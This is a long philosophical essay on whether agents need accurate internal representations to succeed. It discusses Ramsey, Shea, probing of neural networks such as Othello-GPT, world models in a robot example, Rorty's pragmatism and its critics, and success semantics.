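# Whether agents need accurate internal representations of the world to act successfully

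## What it means for an agent to represent the world

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers have all asked whether an agent needs an accurate internal representation of the world to act successfully. In this literature, an agent is anything that acts on its surroundings towards some end, including people, rats, robots and programs that play board games. Psychologists have mostly assumed that the answer is yes. According to *Representation Reconsidered* (Ramsey, 2007), no theoretical idea has been as central to the sciences of the mind since behaviourism collapsed in the 1950s as the idea of inner states that stand for something else. Doubters have had various concerns, including truth and how to build a robot that works.

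Two people walk every morning from the same house to the same station. One has memorised the sequence of turns, and the other knows the street plan. Both arrive equally reliably, so someone who watched them for a year might never learn which was which. When the council closes a street on their route, the first walker reaches the barrier and has no next instruction, while the second works out another way round.

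Roughly speaking, only one of the walkers represented the town, and representation helps when things change. But the walker with the turns has to recognise the bakery, so presumably something in her head stands for it. The plan was wrong about one street, because it did not show the closure, and it helped because it was right about the others. Accuracy is also relative to a way of describing the world. For example, a plan that leaves out the hills can be accurate about every street and still be inadequate for a cyclist.

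### Three claims that share a word

Much confusion comes from using "representation" for three different claims.

The correspondence claim, which comes from epistemology (the theory of knowledge), is that a belief or sentence is true because it stands in a certain relation to reality, called correspondence. Richard Rorty, who saw knowledge as a matter of habits of action for coping with reality, wanted to drop this claim. The claim about inner representation, which comes from cognitive science, is that states inside an agent stand for things outside it, and that the agent behaves as it does partly because of them. AI researchers are often interested in a third claim, that the agent encodes enough about its environment for someone to predict what will follow from its actions.

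Suppose the walker has an excellent street plan in her head and can predict where each turn leads. A philosopher who rejects the correspondence theory can agree that she has this inner representation and that it guides her reliably, and still deny that "it corresponds to the town" explains anything more.

A person with no street plan in her head can still be sure which corner she is standing on. One of her inner states then represents something outside her, namely her position. But she doesn't know which street leads where, so she can't predict where a turn will take her.

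A person could get around a town using a memorised list of the shortest routes from every corner to every other corner, instead of a street plan. She would look up the route she needed and follow it. Anyone who copied out the list could draw the street plan from the entries for neighbouring corners, so the list contains the information needed for prediction. But she has no state that she uses as a stand-in for the layout of the town.

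Correspondence can also hold by itself. Suppose she correctly believes that the station lies north of the river. A correspondence theorist will call the belief true because of where the station and the river are, regardless of what is happening in her brain. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, whose views Shea (2018) discusses in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, ascribe beliefs to a whole person based on how she behaves, without committing themselves to a physical item inside her that carries the belief's content. She could also predict very little about the streets from this one true belief about the station.

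Evidence for one claim needs a further argument before it supports another. For example, finding a map in a rat's brain does not settle what truth is, and proving that a capable agent must contain predictive information does not show that the agent uses that information as a representation.

### When an inner state counts as a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any pattern of activity in a network a representation if it correlates with some feature of the input. Philosophers usually require more, and *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) sets out three conditions. First, an internal state must carry information about the thing it represents, which means that the two reliably vary together. Second, the system must use that information, so that changing the state changes behaviour in a way that fits what the state is supposedly about. Third, it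 must be possible for the state to misrepresent the thing.

A representation must be capable of error, so it cannot simply be about whatever causes it. Suppose that flies cause a certain state in a frog's brain, and that passing bees sometimes cause it too. If the state were about whatever causes it, it would be about flies-or-bees and could never be mistaken. To allow for error, most naturalistic theories appeal to function, meaning what evolution or learning selected the state for. If selection favoured the state because it helped frogs catch flies, the state is mistaken when a bee triggers it.

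Tree rings fail this test, though they covary very reliably with a tree's age. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that the rings carry information about age whether or not anyone looks at them. Even if he is right, no process inside the tree uses the number of rings to do one thing at twenty years and another at forty. The tree also can't get its own age wrong. If it lays down an extra ring in an odd season, the error belongs to the forester who counts the rings and overestimates its age.

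The rings lack a user. Ramsey, in the chapter *Demands on a representational theory*, takes this point from the American philosopher Charles Peirce and illustrates it with driftwood that happens to form a map to a nearby lake. The wood represents nothing until somebody uses it to find the lake. This answer works for maps and road signs, but inside a head it threatens a regress, because an inner reader who understood the map would need a mind of its own, with further maps in it.

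Ramsey calls the resulting problem the job description challenge. Anyone who posits an inner representation has to say, in causal or computational terms, what the state does that makes it serve as a representation, without assuming a little reader inside the system who interprets it. Explaining how the state gets its content is a separate task. A compass needle is about magnetic north because it covaries with magnetic north, but someone could understand that without knowing that people use compasses to navigate. Ward (2026) also separates these two questions and treats being a representation as a matter of playing a particular role in a system. The role described must be one that makes the state a representation, just as a biologist who calls an organ a pump must show that it does more than absorb a chemical.

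Ramsey thinks that, by this standard, a great many of the "representations" in neuroscience and neural-network modelling are like the sponge. A state that responds to a stimulus and triggers the next step is a relay, and calling it a relay leaves nothing out of the explanation. Map-like models do better. He compares two imaginary cars on an S-shaped track. In one, a rod turns the steering wheel the opposite way when pushed inwards. In the other, a rudder runs along a groove inside the car, and the front wheels take the rudder's direction. Both cars get round the bend, but only the groove stands in for the track, since the second car steers by the groove's shape and gets round because that shape matches the bend's. The cars differ in roughly the same way as the two walkers, but they have no minds.

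Resemblance is easy to find, however. Shea points out that the pebbles scattered on Horse Guards Parade in London already match the towns, mountains and rivers of India, if one is free to choose which pebble goes with which town. The enormous labour of the Survey of India produced something more useful, a match that Shea calls exploitable. In an exploitable match, some relation among items inside a system mirrors a relation among things outside it, as distance on paper mirrors distance on the ground. The system's processing must also be systematically sensitive to the inner relation, and the outer relation must matter to what the system does. Such a match gives the inner items content when the match itself helps to explain how the system manages its task.

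His main example is how a rat finds its way to food. Place cells in the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, each fire when the animal is at a particular spot. Learning links the cells, so that one cell's firing tends to set off others whose spots are nearby. The rat can then run through these links to find the shortest route back to food. Co-activation between cells corresponds to nearness between places, the rat's route-finding depends on that co-activation, and nearness matters for getting fed. Co-activation between two cells therefore represents their places as near each other. If the cells misrepresent where the rat is, it sets off in the wrong direction and misses the food. Correct representation thus explains success and misrepresentation explains failure, which is the kind of explanation Ramsey asked for.

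Shea accepts plain correlation more readily than Ramsey does. He allows that a state can have content because it correlates with something, provided that the correlation explains how the system reliably reaches an outcome stabilised by evolution, learning or the organism's own survival. Like Ramsey, he excludes cases where talk of representation adds nothing to the mechanical description, such as saying that a rifle's firing pin "represents" the pull of the trigger. *Representation Re-construed* defends the view that Ramsey attacks, but only for systems construed as organisms. This fits how scientists talk, but it makes whether a system represents anything depend partly on how people view the system, which is awkward when the system is a robot and people disagree about how to view it.

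None of this is settled. Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, has argued that Shea's account relies on an unacknowledged pragmatic element and leaves content with no explanatory role. Shea has replied at length. His theory also can't show by itself that success needs accuracy, because it determines what a state represents partly by what explained the system's past successes. The tendency of accurate representations to explain success is therefore largely built into the theory. Whether a particular successful agent has any such representations remains open, and observing its success is not enough to answer that question.

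To find out what a neural network represents, researchers have to examine its internal activity. They begin with a probe, a small separate program trained to detect some feature from that activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it may show little more. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) illustrates this problem with Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe can read the board position from the network's activity. But the network could conceivably store only the list of moves, while the probe has learned the rules and computes the position from that list. So researchers also edit the activity and check whether the network's next move changes to suit the edited board.

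A similar edit can test for error. Suppose a language model follows a singular subject with a plural verb. Millière and Buckner suggest probing the state that seems to encode the subject's number. If the probe reads "plural", and pushing the state towards "singular" corrects the verb, that is decent evidence that the model misrepresented the subject. This inference requires a theory of what the state has the function of representing, because the experiment alone can't distinguish a false representation from a state that merely relays a signal incorrectly.

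### State maps, world models and policies

A small example introduces the terms needed for the prediction claim. A cleaning robot works in a flat with a kitchen, a hall and a study in a row. The state is the room the robot is in. The robot has two actions, go left and go right, and it stays where it is if a wall is in the way. The door from the hall to the study sticks, so pushing it from the hall side works nine times in ten.

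| Room now | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Kitchen | Hall |
| Hall | Kitchen | Study (0.9) or hall (0.1) |
| Study | Hall | Study |

Each number is a transition probability, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Where the table shows a single room, the probability is 1. In symbols, P(study | hall, go right) = 0.9.

A goal is a condition for the robot to bring about, such as being in the study. A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in each state, given the goal if there is one. If the robot can't tell the rooms apart, the action may depend instead on what the robot has done and sensed so far.

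A state map encodes how things are now. For the robot, that is just which room it is in; in a board game, it is the position of the pieces. A world model is anything that lets one predict the result of each action in each state. For the robot, that means the whole table, in whatever form the robot stores it. A robot with a perfect state map may know that it is in the hall but not know what lies to the right.

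Papers on AI do not always keep to this distinction. Millière and Buckner minimally define a world model as a representation that preserves the structure of what it represents and affects behaviour. An encoding of the Othello board can meet that definition and still be, in the terms above, a state map. They also note a stricter use of the phrase, common in cognitive science, which requires that the system can run the model "offline" to simulate what would happen next. They know of no evidence that Othello-GPT simulates future moves this way, and they allow that it may simply have learned a sophisticated policy. In a headline about a network, "has a world model" could have either meaning.

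In the flat, whether the robot needs a world model also depends on what counts as success. If its only task is to reach the study, the policy "always go right" works from every room. From the kitchen, this takes about 2.1 moves on average, one to reach the hall and 1/0.9 to get through the sticky door, and no policy does better. The robot can do this without a world model, and without even knowing which room it is in.

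Many tasks require more. To reach the hall on request, the robot has to go right from the kitchen and left from the study, so it must somehow keep track of which side it is on. It could still manage with a list that gives the right action for every pair of room and goal. In a building with 100 rooms and two actions in each, that list has 10,000 entries, while a table of what each action does has only 200. The table is more compact, but the long list may already contain it implicitly, as the walker's list of routes contained the street plan.

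An agent may also need to succeed under new conditions. If the study door jams for good and a builder knocks a doorway from the kitchen straight into the study, a robot that always goes right will push at the jammed door until its battery runs out, unless it can learn. It might learn by trial which actions now work (model-free learning), or it might correct its table and use that to work out a new route (model-based learning). Until the robot has bumped into the jammed door and come across the new doorway, its world model is wrong about both. But the remaining entries in the table still hold, so the robot can combine them with what it has found out and head back from the hall through the kitchen, a route to the study that it has never taken.

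## Rorty's case that coping does not need correspondence

Most people would say that the robot pushing at a jammed door fails because its table no longer matches the flat. The American philosopher Richard Rorty (1931–2007) had no objection to such everyday remarks, but he objected to the general theory that philosophers build on them, in which beliefs succeed because they correspond to reality. In *Consequences of Pragmatism*, Rorty (1982) denied that modern science helps us to cope because it corresponds to anything: "it just plain enables us to cope".

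In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*, Rorty (1979) attacked an old picture of the mind as "a great mirror, containing various representations", some accurate and some not, which philosophers could study without doing experiments. In this picture, knowing something means having an accurate representation of it, and philosophers have the special job of explaining which representations deserve trust, a job Rorty wanted to abolish.

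He never laid his case out as premises and a conclusion, and he revised it over more than twenty years. Five steps capture most of it:

1. People justify beliefs by means of other beliefs, never by holding a belief up against a bare object.
2. Nobody can step outside every description of the world in order to compare one of them with the world itself.
3. The world causes people to hold beliefs, but a cause is not yet a reason.
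4. Since Darwin, it makes more sense to see language as a tool that a species developed than as a mirror.
5. So "this belief accurately represents reality in itself" explains nothing that "this belief is useful for our purposes" does not.

### Justification, comparison and causes

The claim about justification combines the work of two American philosophers, Wilfrid Sellars and W. V. O. Quine. Sellars rejected the view, held by many empiricists, that a raw sensation, which they called the given, can support a belief without needing any support itself. Suppose someone sees a ripe tomato and comes to believe that it is red. Sellars argued that a raw sensation can't support this belief, because it is not a claim that anything is so. If the experience does amount to a claim, such as "that looks red", then having it requires other knowledge, for example about how things look in normal light. Quine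 rejected the idea that some statements are true purely because of what their words mean, so that no experience could count against them. He thought scientists could give up any statement if they made enough changes to other statements.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* (2001) explains that Rorty saw these as one argument against the division between what the world gives and what the mind adds. He thought that without this division, we understand knowledge once we understand how people justify their beliefs to each other, and we no longer need to think of it as accurate representation. He called this view epistemological behaviourism. It concerns what counts as a good reason and has little to do with behaviourist psychology, which avoided talk of inner states.

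Even if Sellars and Quine are right about justification, a defender of correspondence can reply that her theory is about truth. A jury can have excellent reasons to convict the wrong man. Its verdict is then justified, but false because somebody else committed the crime. Rorty has to show that a theory of truth adds nothing to this explanation of why the verdict is false. He held that every useful sentence has its own local explanation, which a physicist or a poet might give, and that philosophers have no general explanation that underlies them all.

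Rorty thought we cannot compare a belief with the bare world to see whether they match, which would be the obvious way to prove him wrong. He called this "the impossible attempt to step outside our skins". To check a street plan against a street, one has to look at the street, and what one reports seeing is another description. Smith (2022), in *Antirepresentationalism Before and After Rorty*, quotes a later passage in which Rorty borrows Thomas Nagel's phrase "climbing out of our own minds" for the same attempt. Almost everyone accepts that it is impossible. Price (2026), in *On the Road with Rorty, Davidson, and Ramberg*, calls this doctrine "linguistic imprisonment" and considers it a platitude that realists and idealists accuse each other of forgetting.

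Less follows from the platitude than Rorty thought. Two trees in an unexplored forest can be the same height though nobody has ever measured them, and a belief might likewise correspond to reality though nobody can inspect the relation. Rorty anticipated this reply and admitted that realists would accuse him of begging the question, since they think a thing's nature can differ from our test for it. He relied here on a maxim, which Price quotes from a later paper, that a difference which makes no difference to practice should make none to philosophy. Much of the argument depends on this maxim, which a realist need not accept.

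People also use language when they study how words relate to the world. One of Price's examples is colour. A speaker says "That's red" when the tomato puts her visual system into a certain state, though on one account she is talking only about the tomato. Scientists might discover that creatures with different eyes would never have acquired the concept of red. They would be learning about a word, its speakers and their surroundings, and they would state this discovery in language like any other.

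Rorty accepted that the world constantly acts on us, as when a tomato causes us to believe that it is red. But a blow to the head can cause someone to believe that she is Napoleon without giving her a reason to believe it. If causes as such are not reasons, it seems that the world never gives us reasons for our beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly describes his antirepresentationalism as the denial that we have any relations to the world other than causal ones.

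That denial goes well beyond the premise. Some causes produce true beliefs far more reliably than others, which is why we trust beliefs caused by eyesight more than beliefs caused by a blow to the head. According to Donald Davidson, the American philosopher on whom Rorty leaned most, the causes of beliefs also help to determine what the beliefs are about. An interpreter works out what a speaker means partly by noticing what in their shared surroundings prompts her to speak. For Davidson, this triangle of speaker, interpreter and world fixes what she thinks and says. If so, the tomato that causes a belief also helps to make it a belief about tomatoes, and the belief is then true only if the tomato is as she takes it to be.

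### Language as a tool

Rorty makes his appeal to Darwin most clearly in *Pragmatism* (1998), his entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that a species could develop language gradually, just as it could develop spears or pots. He finds it harder to explain how a species could acquire the ability to represent the universe as it really is, rather than as the species finds it useful to describe. Elsewhere he compares human vocabularies to the anteater's snout and the bowerbird's skill at weaving. He also describes a single scale of increasingly complex adjustments that begins with amoebas responding to changes in water temperature and includes bees dancing and people starting revolutions.

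This is the weakest of the steps, because some tools work by picturing things. A street plan does, and so does the honeybee's dance, one of Rorty's own examples. The angle between a returning bee's dance and the vertical matches the angle between the sun and the food, and other bees fly in the direction it indicates. Natural selection could favour a dance that matches the direction of food for the same sort of reason that it favours a long snout. Rorty can answer that the dance shows the food in bee terms, for bee purposes, and does not show the universe as it is in itself. But then his argument from Darwin counts only against representations of the universe as it is in itself.

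The comparison of language with tools also fails in one way that Rorty himself noticed. We cannot put language down and ask whether it suits the world, as a carpenter can put down a hammer and judge whether it suits the nail, because asking requires language.

Rorty borrows a joke from Molière, whose doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power". The doctor has only renamed what he had to explain, whereas a chemist can explain the effect by describing the drug's microstructure. Rorty thought that "this theory works because it corresponds to reality" was as empty as the doctor's answer, and asked what would explain a theory's success the way microstructure explains the drug's effect. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown how to define truth for a formal language, so that "snow is white" is true just when snow is white. But both supporters and critics of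 correspondence can use this definition, so it leaves open what correspondence consists in. Realists reply by pointing to the success of science.

A street plan has something like a microstructure, in what Shea calls an exploitable match with the town, and the walker steers by that match. If a printer swapped two street names, we could predict which wrong corner she would end up at, which we could not do from "the plan is useful to her". But this explanation does not extend to everything true. Rorty's list of truths includes "Love is better than hate" and "2 plus 2 is 4", and it is hard to see what kind of matching these could share with a street plan. His argument therefore works rather well against a general theory of why true beliefs succeed, but fails against explanations of how particular maps do. He half conceded this when he added that, if "true" does explain anything, someone needs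 to spell out the structure of the explanations.

### Davidson's denial that beliefs represent

In his encyclopedia entry, Rorty quotes Davidson's 1989 remark that "Beliefs are true or false, but they represent nothing". Davidson thought we were better off without representations, and without the correspondence theory that goes with them, because they encourage relativism. If we think of beliefs as pictures, we start to wonder whether other people's pictures show a different world.

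One of his reasons was an argument that philosophers call the slingshot. A belief that represented something would need something to represent, and the usual candidate is a fact. The slingshot is supposed to prove that all true sentences correspond to the same fact. In a simplified version, let S be "the station lies north of the river" and let R be "Paris is in France", and suppose that both are true. Let n(S) be short for "the number that is 1 if the station lies north of the river, and 0 if it does not", and let n(R) be the same sort of phrase about Paris. Then:

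- S is logically equivalent to "n(S) = 1".
- Since S and R are both true, n(S) and n(R) pick out the same number. Putting one phrase in place of the other turns "n(S) = 1" into "n(R) = 1".
- "n(R) = 1" is logically equivalent to R.

If logically equivalent sentences correspond to the same fact, and replacing one phrase for a thing with another phrase for the same thing leaves the fact unchanged, then S and R correspond to the same fact, and so do any two truths. Correspondence to that single fact could hardly explain why a belief about the station gets anyone to the station. Defenders of facts often reject the substitution, because the description n(S) mentions the station while the description that replaces it mentions Paris.

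Even if the slingshot argument works, it applies only to beliefs, sentences and facts. Davidson ascribed beliefs only to whole people, so his denial that beliefs represent anything leaves open whether place cells do. He refused to call himself a pragmatist because he associated pragmatism with attempts to reduce truth to what people can justifiably assert. He preferred to treat "true" as a basic, undefined term.

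### What Rorty does not deny

Rorty wholeheartedly accepts that there is a world outside language, most of which is as it is whatever we think about it. He doesn't think a belief is true just because it suits us. But he can't make sense of "the truth about the world" as a further item that exists in addition to the world.

Rorty does not define truth as usefulness. He says that a wise pragmatist will not define truth at all, even as what people could justifiably assert at the end of inquiry. In 1982 he still drew on William James's description of the true as whatever proves itself good in the way of belief, but he soon came to doubt the point of any theory of truth and followed Davidson. By the time of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he held that people can seek truth only by seeking justification, but that justification depends on the audience and truth does not, so a false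 belief does not become true by being comforting.

Rorty also rejected the label of relativist. In his view, people can distinguish the objective from the subjective, or what they found from what they made, whenever the distinction serves a purpose in a particular context. He thought relativists and subjectivists share their opponents' mistake of thinking that such distinctions apply generally.

Tartaglia, in *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*, an essay named after Rorty's book, argues that Rorty's conclusion undermines his own strategy. If people can redescribe the world endlessly, and no description is objectively true, then Rorty's account of knowledge looks like one more redescription, which someone who believes the mind mirrors the world may decline. Rorty responded to such difficulties by suggesting what we should try instead of claiming knowledge. This is consistent, but suggesting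 that people drop a way of talking does not show that those who keep it are mistaken. If psychologists find talk of representation useful, they have a good pragmatic reason to keep using it.

### Maps in brains and machines

In chapter 5 of *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature*, Rorty defended psychologists against Norman Malcolm, a follower of Wittgenstein. Malcolm had argued that they were confused when they postulated inner processes to explain how people remember or recognise things. Rorty replied that philosophers cannot rule such processes out in advance, and that psychologists may postulate whatever helps them to explain behaviour. He extended this tolerance to the inner representations postulated by Jerry Fodor, who thought that minds compute with sentence-like symbols. He denied only that discoveries about such states could settle epistemological questions, by showing which beliefs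 are justified or by answering a sceptic who doubts all of them at once.

Nearly twenty years later, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rorty granted that even an earthworm or a thermostat contains representations in a weak sense, because each has internal arrangements responsible for its reactions to certain stimuli. But he thought it made little sense to ask whether those representations were accurate. He associated a stronger sense of the word with philosophers who take scepticism seriously. In that sense, one can ask whether the description of the universe that best suits human purposes also represents the universe as it is in itself, a question he wanted to give up.

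His two senses leave a large gap between them. A thermostat that reads three degrees high switches the heating off too early, and an engineer with a good thermometer can show the error. A rat's place cells can register the wrong arm of a maze. The engineer and the experimenter describe these errors in terms they have chosen, degrees and arms of a maze, so neither error involves the universe as it is in itself. Rorty had no good reason to exclude this middle sense. By his own account, the contrast between appearance and reality has good uses relative to a context and an interest, and checking a thermostat is one of them.

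Rorty's thesis allows for maps in brains or machines, and it is compatible with the claim that capable agents encode enough to predict their surroundings. He said that he tended to view natural science as being in the business of controlling and predicting things, and a table of transition probabilities in a robot's memory helps with both. Researchers who find such a table have therefore not refuted him. Rodney Brooks built robots that got about without a central model of their surroundings, but that did not confirm Rorty's view of truth either.

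Unlike Rorty, some cognitive scientists make a claim about what is inside the head. Smith connects Rorty with enactive theorists, who study cognition as an organism's active engagement with its environment. One of them, Daniel Hutto, holds that the neural activity behind basic cognition anticipates and coordinates responses without representing how the world is. Experiments on brains bear on Hutto's claim in a way that they do not bear on Rorty's. Smith notes important differences of motive and interest between Rorty and these theorists, and Rorty's arguments about justification do little to support their claims about the brain.

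### Answerability and contact

John McDowell agrees with Rorty that the mind is not a mirror of the world, and with Sellars that a raw sensation cannot justify anything. But in *Mind and World* (1994) he argues that if the world could only cause beliefs, and never give anyone a reason to hold them, it would be hard to see how those beliefs could be about the world. He proposes that experience already involves concepts. Someone who sees that a tomato is red is aware of a fact about the tomato, and that fact gives her a reason to believe it is red. Thinkers can then be answerable to the world, meaning that how things are determines whether they have judged correctly, without needing an inner picture to compare with it.

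Rorty devoted an essay to this idea and answered, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, that it is empty to suppose that the nature of the world gives us reasons to choose one vocabulary for coping with it over another. This is fair as a point about vocabularies. Nothing about tomatoes obliges anyone to sort them by colour, and a chemist might prefer to sort them by acidity. But McDowell's point also applies to beliefs within a vocabulary. Once people sort tomatoes by colour, they cannot turn a green one red by agreeing that it is. Rorty found such cases less interesting, and wrote that "what matters in the end are changes in the vocabulary". But when someone is trying to reach a station, whether she arrives depends on her beliefs within a vocabulary.

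Charles Taylor and Hubert Dreyfus think that Rorty never gave up the view of the mind he attacked. In *Retrieving Realism* (2015) they trace this view to Descartes, for whom the mind reached the outer world only through its own ideas. They argue that if only a belief can justify a belief, then beliefs stand between the mind and the world as ideas did for Descartes. In their example, someone goes into a room to check whether a picture hangs crooked. He does not compare one belief with another, because he has no view until he looks. They think this kind of checking rests on skilled coping, such as reaching for a cup or keeping one's footing on a stair, in which a person adjusts to the things themselves before forming any belief about them.

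Rorty died before the book came out, but he had answered Taylor's earlier essays in *Truth and Progress* (1998). He thought that once people give up the old picture, the only realism left is the commonplace that true beliefs are true because things are as they are, which he had never disputed. He could have added that he had always allowed for contact with the world, since causes are a kind of contact.

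This does not quite meet the objection. A climber who misjudges a hold and slips has got something wrong about the rock, even if she formed no belief about it. Rorty's own scale, from amoebas up to revolutions, suggests that getting things right or wrong begins well before language, yet his account of justification begins with people who give each other reasons. Still, being in contact with something does not require representing it. Dreyfus argued for decades that skilled action mostly does not need inner representations, so he and Taylor defend realism while doubting that such representations explain how we get about.

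### Tracking the world and making claims about it

Huw Price, who argued with Rorty in print, keeps more of the idea of representation than Rorty did. Price (2013), in *Pluralism, ‘world’ and the primacy of science*, separates two notions of representation that philosophers conflate. In the first, e-representation (with "e" for environment), one thing tracks another, as a fuel gauge does when its needle varies with the level in the tank. The second, i-representation, is a matter of the role that a state or sentence plays inside a system of thought or talk, for instance as something people can assert, deny and use as a premise. "Stealing is wrong" and "2 plus 2 is 4" clearly have this role. Whether they also track anything is a separate question, and Price thinks that many of our claims have other functions.

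A biologist can therefore ask whether bee dances vary with the direction of food without a theory of truth. Price argues that defenders of correspondence assume that whatever plays the inferential role must also track something, so they look for moral facts or numbers for it to track. If Price is right, Rorty was justified in rejecting that assumption, but rejecting it gave him no reason to think that tracking never explains success. Price developed the distinction between inferential role and tracking after Rorty's death, so Rorty never replied to it.

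Rorty and Price did disagree about truth. Rorty applied his maxim to dismiss the difference between truth and justification, arguing that it makes no difference to anyone's decisions about what to do. In a paper he first gave in 1999 with Rorty in the room, Price answered that it makes a large difference to how people talk to each other. He called truth "the grit that makes our individual opinions engage with one another". If people stated opinions about bridges the way they state their favourite flavours of ice cream, one could say that a bridge is safe and another that it isn't, each with good grounds, and neither would think the other mistaken. They would have nothing to argue about. We do argue, because we take a disagreement to mean that somebody is wrong, however well justified that person may be.

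Rorty replied by invoking Davidson, and doubted that speakers who didn't treat truth as something beyond justification could have a language at all. Price thinks this reply counts against Rorty, because if nobody could speak a language without distinguishing truth from justification, the distinction makes about as much difference to practice as any could. Price's argument doesn't bring back correspondence, though, because he can explain what people do with the idea of truth without saying how true claims relate to the world.

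He is closer to Rorty about where our descriptions come from. He asks whether any speaker could use our concepts or only one with a constitution like ours, and whether all our concepts do the same job. He considers both questions empirical. If the concepts do different jobs and depend on how we are built, then our way of describing the world belongs to creatures like us, and we could not simply choose to abandon it. In that case, even if an agent's internal state tracked the environment very reliably, we would still report its accuracy in terms that differently built creatures might not share.

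## Whether practical success shows that beliefs are true

People's successes seem to call for explanation, whatever terms they use to describe them. Rorty granted that science "enables us to cure diseases, blow up cities, and the like". Realists ask how it could do these things if its statements did not match the way things are.

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, gave this question its best-known form. *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003) reports his claim that the success of science would be a miracle if scientific theories were not true. This "no miracles" argument is an inference to the best explanation, like a doctor's diagnosis of measles from a rash. For example, chemists predict how thousands of compounds will behave, and they are mostly right. That success is what one would expect if chemical theory is at least roughly true, but it would take astonishing luck if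 the theory were false.

Whitcomb (2004), in *Kitcher, Correspondence, and Success*, distinguishes two conclusions that philosophers have drawn from success. The first is that successful theories are true. The second is that we can't fully explain success unless truth consists in correspondence. Rorty could accept the first, since he was happy to call well-established science true, but the second contradicts his view.

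### Kitcher's map

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, argues for the second conclusion with an everyday example. Ophelia uses a map of Elsinore and nearly always gets where she is going, whether to the brook, the chapel or the graveyard. Wrenn sets out Kitcher's argument in *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* in order to reject it. He calls Ophelia's record systematic success, meaning that many related actions rely on the same beliefs and mostly succeed. Explaining each of her walks separately would not explain the pattern, just as explaining why each man in a town is male would not explain the ratio of men to women.

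Kitcher calls Ophelia's action psychologically pertinent if it is what she would do, given her map and her wish to reach the brook. He calls it effectively pertinent if it would get her to the brook, provided the map is accurate. Although the first depends on Ophelia's psychology and the second on Elsinore's geography, the same action fits both descriptions on walk after walk. Kitcher's explanation is that the items in her head are causally connected to the brook and the chapel, and that those places stand in the spatial relations her map represents.

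Wrenn thinks the causal relations do not help explain success. On the theory Kitcher defends, an item in Ophelia's head refers to the brook because of how it came about. But the same kind of history could fix the content of a map that has most of Elsinore in the wrong place, so the history is not enough for success. It doesn't make success more likely either, just as drawing unicorns doesn't make unicorns more likely to exist. Nor is it necessary. Suppose lightning destroys the part of Ophelia's brain that stores the map, and an exact duplicate forms in its place by chance. The duplicate was not caused by any contact with Elsinore, but Ophelia still walks to the graveyard as reliably as before.

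This seems right about the history, but the duplicate still matches the town, and Ophelia relies on that match to find her way, as the walker with the street plan did. Wrenn accepts this, but he points out that "correspondence" can simply mean that things tend to be where the map shows them, which one can say without any causal theory of truth. Kitcher's example therefore adds to the case for explaining how particular maps work, but it does not support a general theory of truth.

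### Defining belief by success

The two kinds of pertinence may coincide because of what a belief is. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (not the Ramsey who set the job description challenge) made a suggestion of this kind in 1927. He considered a chicken that avoids a certain sort of caterpillar. This behaviour is useful if, and only if, the caterpillars are poisonous, so we might call it a belief that they are poisonous.

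In the 1990s J. T. Whyte developed this remark into a theory called success semantics. On this theory, a belief's truth condition is the condition under which the actions that it and a desire jointly cause would satisfy that desire. More exactly, a state *b* is the belief that *p* if *p* is the weakest condition such that, for every desire *d*, the action that *b* and *d* jointly cause would satisfy *d* if *p* held. The definition requires the weakest condition because a stronger one, such as "there is water in the well and it is Tuesday", would also guarantee success, even though the day is irrelevant.

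Suppose a woman is in some state *b*, and we want to know what she believes. When she is thirsty, *b* leads her to take a cup to the well. This would quench her thirst if the well held water, but also if it held lemonade, so her thirst alone does not determine the content of *b*. When she wants to wash a shirt, *b* leads her to the well again, and lemonade would not clean the shirt. Each further desire narrows the conditions under which all these actions would succeed, until the only one left is that there is water in the well. That is what she believes, and her belief is false if the well is dry.

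If this theory is correct, true beliefs lead to success more or less by definition. That would clear up Kitcher's puzzle, but it would also weaken the no miracles argument somewhat, because someone who defines truth in terms of success can't also use truth as an independent explanation of success. Wrenn sets success semantics aside for this reason when he discusses correspondence. The theory still doesn't make truth a matter of convenience, because whether the woman gets her water depends on the well.

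Defining belief in terms of the satisfaction of desires may be circular. Water satisfies a person's desire because it is a desire for water. The obvious explanation of what makes it a desire for water is that it leads the person to do things that would get them water if their beliefs were true. But this explanation relies on the notion of belief, which the theory was supposed to define.

Whyte tries to break the circle by starting from basic desires. He takes the object of a basic desire to be whatever removes the desire and makes the agent more likely to repeat what she did. A punch in the stomach might remove a craving for cherries, but it wouldn't make her more likely to seek another punch. Imitation cherries are a harder case, because if she wants real cherries and can't taste the difference, the imitation will remove her desire and reinforce her behaviour just as well. Whyte replies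 that the object of the desire is what would go on having these effects however much her senses improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objects that we can't say which changes to her senses count as improvements unless we already know what she wants.

A more recent version of the theory starts with simpler urges, such as thirst and itches, whose objects are the agent's own experiences. Imitation cherries that taste the same as real ones give her the same experience, so they satisfy an urge for that taste, and there is no error to explain. The theory then builds up in stages from these urges to beliefs and desires about external things. This answers the circularity better, but it has an odd consequence. If a brain in a vat received the same experiences in response to the same commands to its muscles, its simplest beliefs would be about the program that ran the vat, and they could be true. Success at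 that level therefore doesn't show whether an agent is in a town or a good simulation of one.

Actions also rest on several beliefs at once. Suppose there is water in the well, but the rope snaps. The woman's action fails even though her belief about the water is true, and it would be absurd to conclude that this belief was partly about the rope. A defender of the theory can say that success is guaranteed only when all the beliefs behind an action are true, and that we work out what each belief contributes by looking at other actions, where it is combined with different beliefs. The woman might rely on her belief about the rope when she ties up a boat, and on her belief about the water when she uses a pump.

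This reply seems to imply that whenever an action fails, the agent believed something false, even if a meteorite hit the well. *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* accepts a version of this but argues that it is harmless because most of these beliefs are implicit. The woman never thought about meteorites, but according to the paper, if she had formed the belief that nothing would get in her way, her experience of acting would have justified it. Even if this is right, the principle becomes hard to refute, and therefore less informative, if a theorist can always find an implicit false belief after a failure. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that two later revisions of success semantics also leave its problems unsolved.

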